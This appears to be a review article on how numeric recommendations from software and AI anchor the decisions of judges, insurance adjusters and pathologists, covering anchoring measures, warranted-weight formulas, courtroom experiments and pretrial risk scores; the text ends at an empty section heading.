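# Numeric AI recommendations as anchors on human judges, adjusters and negotiators

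## What is an anchor, and when does following a number cost a reviewer independence?

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have just seen, sometimes even when the number is irrelevant to the question. Psychologists have studied it for about fifty years, mostly with trivia questions and prices. It now matters in practice because courts, insurers and hospitals use software that shows officials a number before they have decided anything.

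A judge must sentence a burglar. The file holds the police report, the defendant's record, a letter from the victim, and a program's recommendation of 36 months in prison. The judge may choose any lawful term, reads everything, and imposes 32 months. The order alone does not show whether the judge reached 32 from the evidence or started from the program's figure and reduced it slightly. The same uncertainty arises when an insurance adjuster approves a computed payment or a negotiator answers an opening offer that a model drafted.

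A *recommended number* is a figure that software gives to a *reviewer*, the judge, adjuster or negotiator who makes the final decision and has the authority to change the number. An *override* is a final decision that departs from the recommended number. An *anchor* is any number, whatever its source, that a person sees before making a judgment and that pulls the judgment toward it. A recommended number can work as an anchor, but it can also be good advice, and then the reviewer may be right to move toward it. Most of the difficulty in this subject is telling the two apart.

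### Measuring the pull

The best-known demonstration of anchoring uses a number that subjects had no reason to treat as advice. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported spinning a wheel of fortune, marked from 0 to 100, in front of their subjects. They had rigged it to stop at 10 or 65. Each subject first said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

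The *anchoring index* turns this into a single figure. It is the difference between the typical answers after a high and a low anchor, divided by the difference between the two anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 would mean that the wheel had no effect on answers, and an index of 1 would mean that answers moved point for point with the wheel. Here the typical answer rose by a little over a third of a point for each extra point on the wheel.

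The index depends on how far-fetched the anchors are. Experimenters asked one group whether Gandhi died before or after the age of 9, and another whether he died before or after the age of 140. The groups' average guesses of his age at death were 50 and 67, which gives an index of 17/131, or about 0.13. That is much lower than the wheel's, but even these far-fetched anchors had an effect. To make anchors comparably high and low across questions, Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, asked a separate group for estimates without an anchor, then set their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates.

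*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis with 1,280 comparisons of high against low anchors, finds an average gap of 0.825 standard deviations between the two groups. That is large by the usual conventions of psychology, and it remains large after a correction for publication bias. But the same analysis finds reduced or null effects for random numbers and for numbers that people happen to see in passing. *Anchoring in economics*, which pools 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for goods, finds a moderate effect, smaller than in the early reports, and a larger one where the anchor is not random. The wheel is therefore a poor guide to the typical size of the effect. People respond more to a number that seems to be there for a reason, as a recommended number always does. We should expect a recommendation to influence people more than a wheel does, and part of that influence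 to be justified.

A second measure suits recommended numbers better, because it follows one person through one decision. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the judge in the burglary case had settled on 24 months before seeing the program's recommendation of 36. The final sentence of 32 moved 8 of the 12 months toward the recommendation, so the weight of advice is 8/12, or about 0.67. Staying at 24 would have meant a weight of 0, and adopting 36 a weight of 1.

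*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes some problems with the measure. It is undefined when the first estimate and the advice are the same. It is negative when a person moves away from the advice and above 1 when a person overshoots it, and researchers who clip these values to the range from 0 to 1 may hide part of what happened. It also requires a first estimate, which reviewers seldom record in ordinary practice.

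The anchoring index equals the weight of advice when every reviewer gives the recommended number the same weight, w. Each final decision is then (1 − w) times the reviewer's own estimate plus w times the number. If two similar groups of reviewers see the same case with different numbers, their own estimates are the same on average, so their average decisions differ by w times the gap between the numbers. The anchoring index is that difference divided by the gap, which is w. An experimenter can therefore measure the average weight without asking anyone for a first estimate.

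Typical values vary. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average of about 0.3 in ordinary advice experiments and about 0.54 in a study of general practitioners who judged cancer risk with help from AI. In their own experiment, 28 people trained in pathology estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and again two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. The AI's estimate influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the pathologist's own earlier one did, which the investigators interpreted as moderate anchoring. The pathologists also became more accurate overall, so it is doubtful that the whole shift should be called "bias".

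### Why a number pulls

Psychologists disagree about how an anchor affects the person who sees it, and each explanation calls for a different remedy.

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor, move away from it, and stop too soon. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) describes a later version, due to Epley and Gilovich, in which people try values further and further from the anchor until they reach one plausible enough to accept. A judge who would consider any sentence from 20 to 34 months reasonable would move down from an anchor of 48 and stop near 34, or up from an anchor of 6 and stop near 20. If people anchor because they stop too soon, more time, more effort or a reward for accuracy should reduce anchoring.

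The evidence for that prediction is weak. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested a formal version of the theory, which predicts that estimates stay closer to the anchor when people have less time to adjust. Their four studies, with 898 participants, did not find this effect. The evidence on rewards is mixed. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis, associates incentives with smaller effects, but *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, found that incentives made little or no difference. The metastudy is probably more reliable on this point because it varied the conditions deliberately, whereas a meta-analysis compares studies that differ in many ways at once. But the metastudy also found that people under mental load anchor more, as expected if moving away from an anchor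 takes effort, so the adjustment theory is in doubt but not ruled out.

A different account, associated with Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler, explains anchoring through memory. To decide whether a burglar deserves more or less than 48 months, a judge has to consider the possibility that 48 is right, and in doing so recalls the facts that fit, such as the forced door and the earlier conviction. Those facts are still uppermost in the judge's mind when setting the sentence. Extra time would then do little good if the judge spent it going over the same facts. Deliberately looking for reasons why the number is wrong should help more, and so should forming a view of the evidence before seeing the number. On this account, written reasons are also a weaker safeguard, because the anchored judge's reasons are sincere and come from the file, so a court of appeal could read them closely and find no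 trace of the anchor.

Frederick and Mochon proposed that an anchor distorts the response scale without changing a person's beliefs about the object. After someone has thought about a small number, large numbers feel larger. A weight of 1,000 pounds may seem about right for a giraffe, but excessive to someone who has just considered a much smaller weight. The natural remedy would be to change the scale, for instance by asking a judge to rank the case among earlier cases instead of naming a number of months, or to present other numbers between the anchor and the estimate. *Anchoring without scale distortion* tests the second remedy by placing twelve questions about different values on the same scale between each anchor and its estimate. The anchors still had their effect, and the value people had considered just before the estimate mattered little, although it should have mattered most if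 anchors worked by distorting the scale.

*Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* adds another cause, a reluctance to make an adjustment that feels extreme. *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* distinguishes the bias toward the anchor from the noise in a person's judgment, meaning the width of the range of values that seem plausible. Any explanation has to respect this distinction, because anchoring occurs only when the bias is present, but the noise determines how large the effect becomes. In 11 preregistered experiments with 3,552 adults, anchoring grew as the quantities grew and people's sense of them became vaguer. A number will therefore move a reviewer further when they are pricing chronic pain than when they are pricing a dented door, even if the underlying bias is no stronger, because the range of plausible values is much wider.

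Several of these causes may well operate together, so theory can suggest which remedies to try, but only a trial with real reviewers can show whether they work.

### How much weight a number deserves

Starting from a number and adjusting is often sensible. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, gives the example of a buyer who wants to value a four-bedroom house and starts with the price of the three-bedroom house next door. The neighbour's price is useful information, and under some simplifying assumptions the buyer can calculate exactly how far to move from it.

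Suppose that the case has a correct value, T. The reviewer's own estimate is T plus an error, and the model's number is T plus another error. Assume that both errors average zero, so that neither party leans high or low, and that they are independent, so that knowing one error gives no clue to the other. Write r for the standard deviation of the reviewer's error and m for that of the model's. The reviewer gives the model a weight w, so the final decision is

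decision = (1 − w) × reviewer's estimate + w × model's number

The error in the decision is the same mixture of the two errors. Because the errors are independent, their variances add once one has squared the weights:

variance of the decision's error = (1 − w)² r² + w² m²

This is a quadratic in w with a single lowest point. Its slope is −2(1 − w) r² + 2w m². Setting the slope to zero gives w(r² + m²) = r², and therefore

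warranted weight = r² / (r² + m²)

The *warranted weight* is the weight of advice that would minimise error, given the reliability of the reviewer and the model. It equals the reviewer's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances, so it rises as the reviewer becomes less reliable. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, reach the same result for normally distributed errors by finding the true value that would make the two estimates most likely. In their example, the person's error variance is three times the adviser's, so the advice should get a weight of 75%. They also point out that neither estimate should be discarded as long as both have some error and that error is finite.

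In the burglary example, suppose the standard deviation of error is 6 months for the judge and 4 months for the program. The warranted weight on the program's recommendation is then 36/(36 + 16), or about 0.69. The judge began at 24 months and saw a recommendation of 36, so the sentence should be 24 + 0.69 × 12, or about 32.3 months. The judge imposed 32. Under these assumptions, the shift of eight months, a third of the judge's first figure, is almost exactly what a careful statistician would advise, so a large shift does not by itself prove bias.

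Combining the program's and the judge's estimates with the warranted weight reduces the standard deviation of the final error to about 3.3 months, compared with 4 for the program alone and 6 for the judge alone.

Much of this depends on independence, and independence of errors is a strong assumption. A program that has learned from the past sentences of similar judges will probably share some of their mistakes. If the two errors have a correlation c, the variance gains a further term, 2w(1 − w)c r m, as Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, show for any pair of forecasts. The same minimisation then gives

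warranted weight = (r² − c r m) / (r² + m² − 2c r m)

With the standard deviations still at 6 and 4 months, the results are as follows.

| Correlation of errors | Warranted weight on the model | Standard deviation of the final error (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 3.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 3.9 |
| 0.67 | 1.00 | 4.0 |

Shared errors shift the best weighting toward the more reliable party, here the program, and reduce the benefit of a second opinion. At a correlation of 0.5, the judge's contribution cuts the standard deviation of the final error only from 4 months to 3.9, and at two thirds it contributes nothing. Two thirds is the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, 4/6, and Claeskens and colleagues show that past this ratio the best weight falls outside the range from 0 to 1. The best estimate would then lie beyond the program's figure, away from the judge's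 own estimate, because the judge's disagreement with the program is mostly the judge's own noise. If the judge were the more reliable of the two, the same correlation would lower the weight that the program deserves.

In practice no reviewer knows these variances, and Bednarik and Schultze calculate how misjudging them affects accuracy. By their formula, a judge who overrates their own accuracy threefold relative to the program, measured as a ratio of variances, gives the program a weight of 0.43 instead of 0.69. The final error then has a standard deviation of 3.8 months, compared with 3.6 for a plain average of the judge's and the program's figures. Forecasters often get the same result, and Claeskens and colleagues explain that this is because estimating the weights adds error, so a combination that relies on them can do worse than a simple average or even one of the original forecasts.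 The warranted weight is more useful for assessing a reviewer's behaviour afterwards than for helping the reviewer decide how much weight to give the program.

A warranted weight also doesn't protect the decision from the program's mistakes. If the program's number is too high by e, the decision rises by w × e. At the warranted weight of 0.69, a recommendation that is 10 months too long adds about 7 months to the sentence, even though the judge is weighing the evidence properly. This matters more when many judges use the same program, because they all share its error, whereas their personal errors differ and tend to cancel out across a court.

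A consistent bias in the program also changes the warranted weight. If the program is on average b months too harsh and the judge does not know it, b² adds to the program's error variance, and the warranted weight becomes r²/(r² + m² + b²). With b at 6 months, the weight drops from 0.69 to 36/88, or about 0.41. A judge who knew of the bias could do better by subtracting 6 months from the recommendation and giving it the original weight of 0.69.

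### A test of independence

The arithmetic suggests testing whether a change in the number, with the case held fixed, moves the decision more than the number's reliability warrants. This test doesn't require knowing what the reviewer was thinking.

Suppose two groups of judges read the same burglary file, and the program recommends 30 months to one group and 42 to the other. If the average sentences are 27 and 36 months, a 12-month change in the number has moved the decision by 9 months. That is a weight of 0.75, slightly more than the warranted 0.69. If the averages were 29 and 33, the weight would be 0.33, and the judges would be making too little use of the program. A reviewer keeps independent judgment, in this sense, by moving as far as the number's quality justifies and no further.

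A wheel spin contains no information about the case, so it warrants zero weight, and any movement toward the number is an error. *Context of advice* makes the same point about advice from a random number generator, and adds that someone who splits the difference with a true expert gives the expert too little weight. Experiments with dice and wheels are still valuable, even though their effects are smaller, because only with irrelevant numbers can researchers call the result a bias without first estimating a variance.

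Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017), in *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, extended this from trivia anchors to advice. In four experiments, people shifted toward advice even when it was introduced as useless. The shift remained after the researchers accounted for any intention to use the advice, and it did not depend on how good the advice was. This suggests that movement toward a recommended number combines a considered response to its quality with an anchoring effect that occurs regardless of quality. Only the anchoring effect is a loss of independence, but a single measured weight includes both.

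Whether a reviewer relies too much on a number can depend on whether we judge by the number's actual accuracy or by what the reviewer could have known about it. Collins discusses an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which online workers predicted, with help from a model, whether students would pass a class. The experimenters told the workers that the model was 85% accurate and chose practice examples to match, then reversed eight of its predictions in the 36 test cases, which left it 58% accurate. Workers who followed the reversed predictions did worse, and the experimenters called this anchoring bias. Collins objects that the workers used the information they had, and that acting on a false assurance is not a defect of reasoning. The objection seems right about the workers. But a judge who reasonably believes a vendor's inflated claim can still give a defendant too long a sentence.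 A court checking whether its judges reason well should compare the weight they give the program with the weight justified by what they could have known about it. To check whether their decisions are sound, it has to use the program's actual accuracy.

Time pressure raises a similar problem of interpretation. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists leaned more on the AI when they had less time, and took this as a sign that anchoring grows stronger. That may be right, but a hurried pathologist also makes larger errors unaided, which raises r and with it the warranted weight. To separate the two explanations, one would compare the rise in actual weight with the rise in warranted weight. This is possible for tumour percentages because they have a reference value against which to measure both.

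The warranted weight cannot be computed for some decisions. Every formula above measures errors as distances from a correct value, T, but nobody can look up or wait for the just sentence for a burglary or the fair sum for six months of pain. Researchers can measure how widely judges disagree, but disagreement is not the same as error, since a bench could be unanimous and too harsh. They could treat the average sentence as correct and compute a weight from that, but the result would show how closely judges should follow common practice, which may not be just. They can still test judges with numbers that plainly deserve no weight, because judges who move toward such a number fail the test whatever the right sentence may be. When a recommended number does carry some information, researchers can report how far it moved the decision, but whether that was too far is a question for legal or moral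 argument.

The test also works only for groups, not individuals. Röseler, Weber and colleagues drew on more than 50,000 anchored estimates to reach the conclusion in their paper's title, *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*. We can say with some confidence how far a number moved a group of judges, but existing measures don't justify singling out one judge as especially prone to anchoring.

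### Automation bias and distrust of algorithms

Anchoring is easily confused with *automation bias*, which is relying on a machine's output instead of checking the other evidence. Rosbach and colleagues distinguish omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, from commission errors, in which a person adopts a wrong output without examining it critically. They measured commission errors by counting cases in which a pathologist changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's. The rate was about 7%, similar to the 6% to 11% found in earlier medical studies.

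Automation bias and anchoring differ in what the reviewer does with the evidence. An adjuster who approves a computed payment without opening the medical records shows automation bias. Anchoring occurs when an adjuster reads all the records and thinks hard but still settles on a figure too close to the computed one. Some researchers treat anchoring as one facet of automation bias, and an outcome measure such as the 7% rate cannot distinguish them, because a wrong final answer looks the same whether the person skipped the evidence or read it under the influence of the number. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because a rule that forces adjusters to open the records addresses automation bias but may do nothing for an adjuster who already reads them.

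Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake of distrusting an algorithm and giving it less weight than its accuracy justifies. Collins thinks this is the more common problem, since the model outperforms the person in most statistical tasks. Using data from a forecasting study by Dietvorst and colleagues, Collins compared people who had chosen to rely on a model with the model alone. People who could adjust its forecasts by at most 10 did about as well as the model, while those who could change 10 of its forecasts did worse. Collins also cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone.

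In the burglary example, a judge who gave the program a weight of 0.2 would override it heavily and might look independent. But the standard deviation of the judge's final error would be about 4.9 months, larger than the program's 4 months without a judge. The judge could still be anchored, too. Schultze and colleagues found that people drift toward advice whatever its quality, so the same reviewer can give too little weight to a good model and too much to a worthless number.

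## How far do irrelevant numbers move judges?

*Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reports that experienced German judges disagreed widely after reading identical case files. Their sentences ranged from acquittal to 15 months for one shoplifter, and from acquittal to five and a half years for one defendant in a rape case, although the judges considered the files realistic and complete. If anchoring grows with the range of values that seem plausible, judges should be fairly easy to influence. Over the past 25 years, researchers have tried to influence them with prosecutors' demands, dice, damages caps and a street address.

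### Prosecutors' demands and loaded dice

Birte Englich and Thomas Mussweiler published the first of the German experiments in 2001. Their subjects were 19 fairly inexperienced trial judges. According to InThinking, a teaching site, they were 29 years old on average and had spent about nine months on the bench. All read the same account of an alleged rape, but the prosecutor demanded 34 months in prison in one version and 2 months in the other. The average sentence was about 29 months with the higher demand and 19 months with the lower one, which gives an anchoring index of roughly 0.31.

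But a prosecutor's demand is a professional opinion, and a judge may be right to give it some weight. Englich and Mussweiler therefore repeated the experiment with a demand from a first-year computer science student, and it still influenced the sentences. Demands also influenced judges who had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to *Anchoring effect*. The only difference Englich found between the experienced judges and the junior lawyers in these studies was that the judges felt much more certain of their equally biased answers.

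In *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) gave practising judges and prosecutors, who had 13 years of experience on average, the file of a woman caught stealing from a supermarket for the twelfth time. The file included a prosecutor's demand of either 3 or 9 months on probation, and the instructions stated that the experimenters had generated this number at random. The participants first said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and then chose a sentence. According to approximate figures in The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?*, they chose about 4 months after seeing the low number and 6 after seeing the high one.

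Some participants might not have believed that the number was random, so in a further experiment participants produced it themselves. Each threw a pair of dice, loaded to total 3 or 9, and wrote the total on the questionnaire as the prosecutor's demand. Those who threw a 3 gave sentences of about 5.3 months on average, and those who threw a 9 gave about 7.8. The index is 2.5/6, or about 0.42, even though 79% of the participants said that the number was not relevant to their decision. These participants were junior lawyers with some initial experience of criminal courts. This is the most famous result in the field, and retellings, such as The Decision Lab's, often present it as a finding about judges.

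Englich also tested numbers that a real judge could conceivably hear. In one experiment, a journalist asked whether the sentence would be higher or lower than a given length, either one year or three. In another, a spectator shouted "Give him five years in jail!" or "Set him free!" Sentences moved toward the number in both experiments.

### Damages, caps and a street address

American researchers have tested larger groups of judges, mostly with questions about money. For *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and federal magistrate judge Andrew Wistrich surveyed 167 federal magistrate judges. In the case they used, reprinted by the legal news site Above the Law, a delivery truck with faulty brakes hit an electrician, who spent months in hospital and will never walk again. One group of judges said how much they would award. The other group first ruled on a motion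 to dismiss, in which the defendant argued that the case did not involve more than $75,000, as federal courts require for this type of lawsuit.

The motion was hopeless because the injuries were obviously worth far more than $75,000. Yet the 50 judges who ruled on it awarded an average of $882,000, 29% less than the $1.25 million average among the 66 who did not. The $75,000 figure comes from a rule about which court may hear a case. It is not an estimate of what this plaintiff lost and should carry no weight in the award, so the experiment is a good test of independence.

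A damages cap is a similar kind of number, because it limits what a court may award in any case but doesn't indicate what a particular injury is worth. In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015) found that judges awarded more compensation when the case materials mentioned a cap. The effect appeared among American, Canadian and Dutch judges. Mentioning the cap raised awards even in Canada, where trial judges should already know about it because the Supreme Court capped damages for pain and suffering in 1978. A legislature that introduces a cap to limit the largest awards may therefore also raise smaller ones.

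The same series of experiments, with more than 600 trial judges in three countries, showed that unintended anchors can affect rulings. Judges gave shorter sentences when they had to state them in months rather than years. They treated a serious offender more leniently if they had just sentenced a minor one to a few months. A plaintiff's mention of an award seen on a court television show also affected how much judges awarded. In separate work, offers made in settlement talks influenced the final award even after the researchers had reminded judges that such offers are inadmissible.

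Every anchor they had tried worked, so Rachlinski and Wistrich looked for one that was plainly absurd. They describe the result in *The Bizarre Effects of Anchoring*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Judges had to fine a bar that had disturbed its neighbours by having a band play on its outdoor deck late at night. Half the judges read that the bar was called "Roadhouse 58" and half that it was called "Roadhouse 11,866", in each case after its street address. The median fine was $1,000 for the first and $1,683 for the second.

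The size of this effect depends on the measure. The fine rose by 68%, but the anchoring index is only about 0.06 (683/11,808) because the two addresses are so far apart. The evidence is also weaker than the sample size suggests. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2026), in *Anchoring's Absurd Influence on Judging*, count 563 judges, and the blog post gives figures for 526, but the difference only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.04). Seven judges imposed a fine of exactly $11,866, which looks more like a misreading, or possibly a joke, than an estimate pulled toward a number. Seven answers among more than 250 can't shift a median very far, so the result doesn't depend on them, but a replication would be useful.

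### Pooled results and a failure to replicate

A 2021 meta-analysis by Piotr Bystranowski and colleagues, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences*, combined 29 experiments on legal decisions, with 8,549 participants. The average effect was 0.58 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.73) in studies that compared people who saw an anchor with a control group who saw none. It was 0.91 (0.69 to 1.12) in studies that had no control group and compared a high anchor with a low one. The second figure is larger because both groups have moved, usually in opposite directions. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.58 means that a typical person who saw a high anchor gave a higher figure than about 72% of the people who saw none.

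Both averages are probably too high. Bystranowski and colleagues found signs of publication bias, which arises when experiments that find no effect go unpublished, and they concluded that the field needs more studies before it can call legal anchoring robust. They also found that very extreme demands still influence judgments, but less strongly, and that effects are somewhat weaker in criminal cases than in civil ones. Professionals were not significantly less affected than laypeople.

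Anchoring has survived the replication crisis in psychology. *Combined Anchoring* (Imhoff and Nickolaus, 2021) cites a large 2014 replication project in which the effects were two to three times larger than in the original studies. But the replicated tasks were general-knowledge estimates, which have correct answers. The evidence that a meaningless number moves a criminal sentence is weaker. *Combined Anchoring* also cites a 2015 study by Andreas Glöckner and Birte Englich in which relevant anchors had an effect but clearly irrelevant ones did not. Englich was the lead researcher on the dice experiment, so this null result cannot be attributed to a hostile or careless replicator.

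A second doubt about the German experiments is that most of them asked participants whether the demand was too high or too low before asking for a sentence, and no court requires a judge to answer that question. Imhoff and Nickolaus note that in one of Englich's studies the anchoring could disappear when she left the question out. In the meta-analysis, however, studies that asked it did not show larger effects. The disagreement matters for software because, unlike a heckler in a courtroom, a screen that makes a reviewer either accept or change a figure comes close to forcing the same comparison.

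The dice result is therefore fragile, and its index of 0.42 is a poor estimate of how far a random number would generally move a sentence. The evidence is much firmer for numbers that judges have some apparent reason to consider, such as a party's demand or a legal limit. Recommended numbers belong to that group.

### Two demands in one trial

A judge in a real trial usually hears more than one number. In German courts, the prosecution asks for a sentence first and the defence replies. Englich argued that this order harms defendants because the judge hears the prosecutor's figure first, and suggested that defence lawyers make their case before the prosecutor does.

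Imhoff and Nickolaus registered their predictions and then tested the argument with 475 law students. The students read a police report, a doctor's report, witness statements and the relevant law on a case of manslaughter. A man had found his partner kissing another man in a bar and killed him with a blow from a bottle. German law allows a wide range of sentences for manslaughter, so the researchers could vary both sides' demands without making any of them implausible. They did not ask the students whether the demands were too high or too low. The table gives the average sentences in months.

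| Prosecution's demand | Defence's demand | Average sentence, prosecution first | Average sentence, defence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| 153 | 75 | 102.9 | 102.6 |
| 153 | 27 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

The prosecution's and defence's demands both affected the sentence, but the order in which they were presented made practically no difference. Raising the prosecution's demand by 48 months added about 13 or 15 months to the sentence, depending on the order, and lowering the defence's by 48 months took off about 17 or 18. In a model fitted to all the answers, each extra month in the prosecution's demand added 0.29 months to the sentence, and each extra month in the defence's added 0.37.

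Speaking second could still put the defence at a disadvantage, though. Englich's experiments indicate that defence lawyers move their recommendation toward the prosecutor's without noticing it. If that happens in practice, the prosecutor gains by speaking first, because the defence's reply is already too close to the opening figure. Imhoff and Nickolaus doubt that prepared, experienced lawyers would be influenced this way, but their experiment could not test it because they set the defence's demand themselves.

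The students' sentences also varied more when the two demands were further apart. When the demands were 30 months apart, the standard deviation of the sentences was 14 or 21 months, depending on the order of the demands. When they were 126 months apart, it was 31 or 28 months, although the midpoint between the demands was the same. Imhoff and Nickolaus infer that some students followed the prosecution and others the defence. The spread would also grow if every student blended both figures but in different proportions, so the data don't show how any one student reached a sentence. They do rule out the idea that everybody simply starts from the midpoint. Under either explanation, a defendant's sentence depends more on who is judging when the demands are further apart.

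As Imhoff and Nickolaus acknowledge, it may have been sensible for the students to take account of both demands, since they came from lawyers who knew the case. Their experiment therefore measures influence under fairly realistic conditions but doesn't prove that the students reasoned badly. The dice experiment could identify an error, but no court would reproduce its conditions.

### What a written case leaves out

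Almost all of these results come from vignettes, short written cases with an invented defendant, so participants' decisions have no consequences for a real defendant. Imhoff and Nickolaus think it highly likely that people process such cases less thoroughly and so rely more on whatever number is available. They may be right, but higher stakes alone may not help much, since paying participants for accuracy made little difference in the metastudy of anchoring.

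The omission of lawyers' arguments is probably more serious. The electrician's lawyer in the truck case would have argued at length that $75,000 was far too low, and would have supplied medical bills, wage records and a demand. A judge who reads only a paragraph of facts has few other figures to consider, and Bystranowski and colleagues found that several prominent numbers in a case seem to limit the effect of any one of them.

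Differences in available time could make irrelevant numbers influence judges more or less in court than in studies. A judge may reflect on a difficult sentence for days, whereas a participant at a judicial conference has minutes to complete a questionnaire. But many real hearings are short too, and judges in a crowded court may have nearly as little time as those participants.

Sentences also track recommendations in actual court cases, where judges face real stakes, hear arguments and have time to deliberate. Englich cites analyses of court files in which sentences closely followed prosecutors' requests, and Imhoff and Nickolaus mention a California court in which the probation officer's suggestion weighed heavily. But these records cannot show whether the recommendations influenced the judges. A brutal crime leads the prosecutor to ask for a long sentence and the judge to impose one, so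 the two figures would rise together even if the request had no effect.

Findings from mock jurors can differ considerably from findings on real juries. In one experiment that Rachlinski and colleagues describe, mock jurors read about a personal injury for which the plaintiff requested no particular sum, $20,000, $5 million or $1 billion. The more the plaintiff requested, the more they awarded, even when the request was $1 billion. In *Damage Anchors on Real Juries* (2011), Shari Diamond, Mary Rose and colleagues studied recordings of civil juries deliberating in Arizona and concluded that fears about the power of lawyers' damages requests are inflated.

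The Arizona study deserves weight because its jurors had sat through a trial, heard the other side and had to defend their figures to one another. A group can reject an outlandish request aloud, which someone answering a questionnaire alone has no occasion to do. But the recordings show how jurors talked about a number, which is good evidence that they don't accept whatever number they hear and weaker evidence that the number had no effect. A juror who scoffs at a demand for $5 million may still settle on a higher figure than if the lawyer had asked for $500,000, and no second jury heard the same case with the smaller request.

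### Arithmetic errors on sentencing worksheets

A good test needs a real court where the official number is sometimes wrong for reasons unrelated to the crime. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, found one in Maryland. Under the state's sentencing guidelines, a worksheet assigns points for the offence and the defendant's record. The points lead to a recommended range, but the judge may depart from it. About one worksheet in ten contained a calculation error. Because the worksheets also recorded the facts used in the calculations, the researchers could work out what each recommendation should have been.

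Addition errors on sentencing worksheets help separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the crime itself. The two are hard to separate in ordinary court records because judges and the people who write guidelines often agree about which crimes are serious, so sentences would resemble the recommendations even if no judge looked at them. An addition error changes the recommendation but not the crime. If judges relied only on the facts, two defendants with the same facts would get the same sentence on average, even if one defendant's worksheet had been added up wrongly.

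The recommendation itself affected sentences, at least for some crimes. In drug cases, its effect was about half as large as the overall association between recommendations and sentences. Suppose, for example, that defendants whose recommendation is 12 months longer receive 8 months more on average. The judge would have added about 4 of those months anyway because the crime was worse, and the other 4 would come from the recommendation. A clerical error that adds 12 months to the recommendation would then keep a person in prison about 4 months longer.

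For violent crimes, Bushway and colleagues found the same pattern when errors made the recommended sentence too high, but judges responded more strongly to errors of the same size that made it too low. They found no effect for property crimes, possibly because judges see so many of these cases that they have their own sense of the usual sentence. They also found tentative evidence that parole boards later undid some of the errors' remaining influence.

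The design depends on the errors being accidental. Mistakes are more likely on complicated worksheets, and someone who thinks a defendant is dangerous might round the points up. Such errors would carry some information about the case, so the judge would be responding partly to the defendant. The design still isolates the effect of the number much better than a comparison of cases with high and low recommendations, where the crimes themselves differ.

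The result also doesn't show that the judges were irrational. If nine worksheets in ten are right and the judge can't tell at a glance which one is wrong, it is reasonable to give the recommendation some weight, and any weight carries part of the worksheet's error into the sentence. As with the pathologists' wrong answers, the data can't separate anchoring from automation bias.

The Maryland study is nevertheless the closest precedent, among the studies of judges, for a mistaken software recommendation. The number came from an official formula, it looked like the correct numbers the judge had seen before, and nobody warned the judge that it was wrong. The judge had full authority to ignore it, and real people served the sentences. The dice experiment shares only the authority to ignore the number. Software is the harder case for two reasons. Anyone with the worksheet could have found a Maryland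 error by hand, but a judge usually cannot recompute a model's output. The Maryland mistakes were also separate slips, some too high and some too low, while a fault in a program can push every similar case in the same direction.

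## Do judges defer to algorithmic risk scores?

The Maryland worksheets gave judges a range of months, the same unit as the sentence. Most software in American criminal courts instead gives them a *risk score*, a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. The judge must decide what the score means for bail or prison. Judges often override these scores in court, although people's ratings follow them closely in laboratory experiments.

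### What the tool computes

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points system that dozens of American jurisdictions give judges to help them decide, soon after an arrest, whether to release the defendant before trial. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) explains that the PSA assigns points for nine factors, including earlier convictions, missed court dates and the defendant's age, but not race or gender. The points produce two scores, each from 1 to 6, for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, plus a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. A second formula, which each jurisdiction adapts to its own policies, converts these into a recommendation, such as cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. The judge receives the scores, the recommendation and the record they are based on, and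 may ignore any or all of them.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judging, reports that most risk assessment tools in use rely on classical statistics rather than machine learning. It also cites a survey of six pretrial tools. If one defendant who goes on to reoffend or miss court and one who does not are picked at random, the first has the higher score between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A score is therefore informative but often wrong about individuals, and much of its information is already in the criminal record, which the judge can read.

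### Scores in the laboratory

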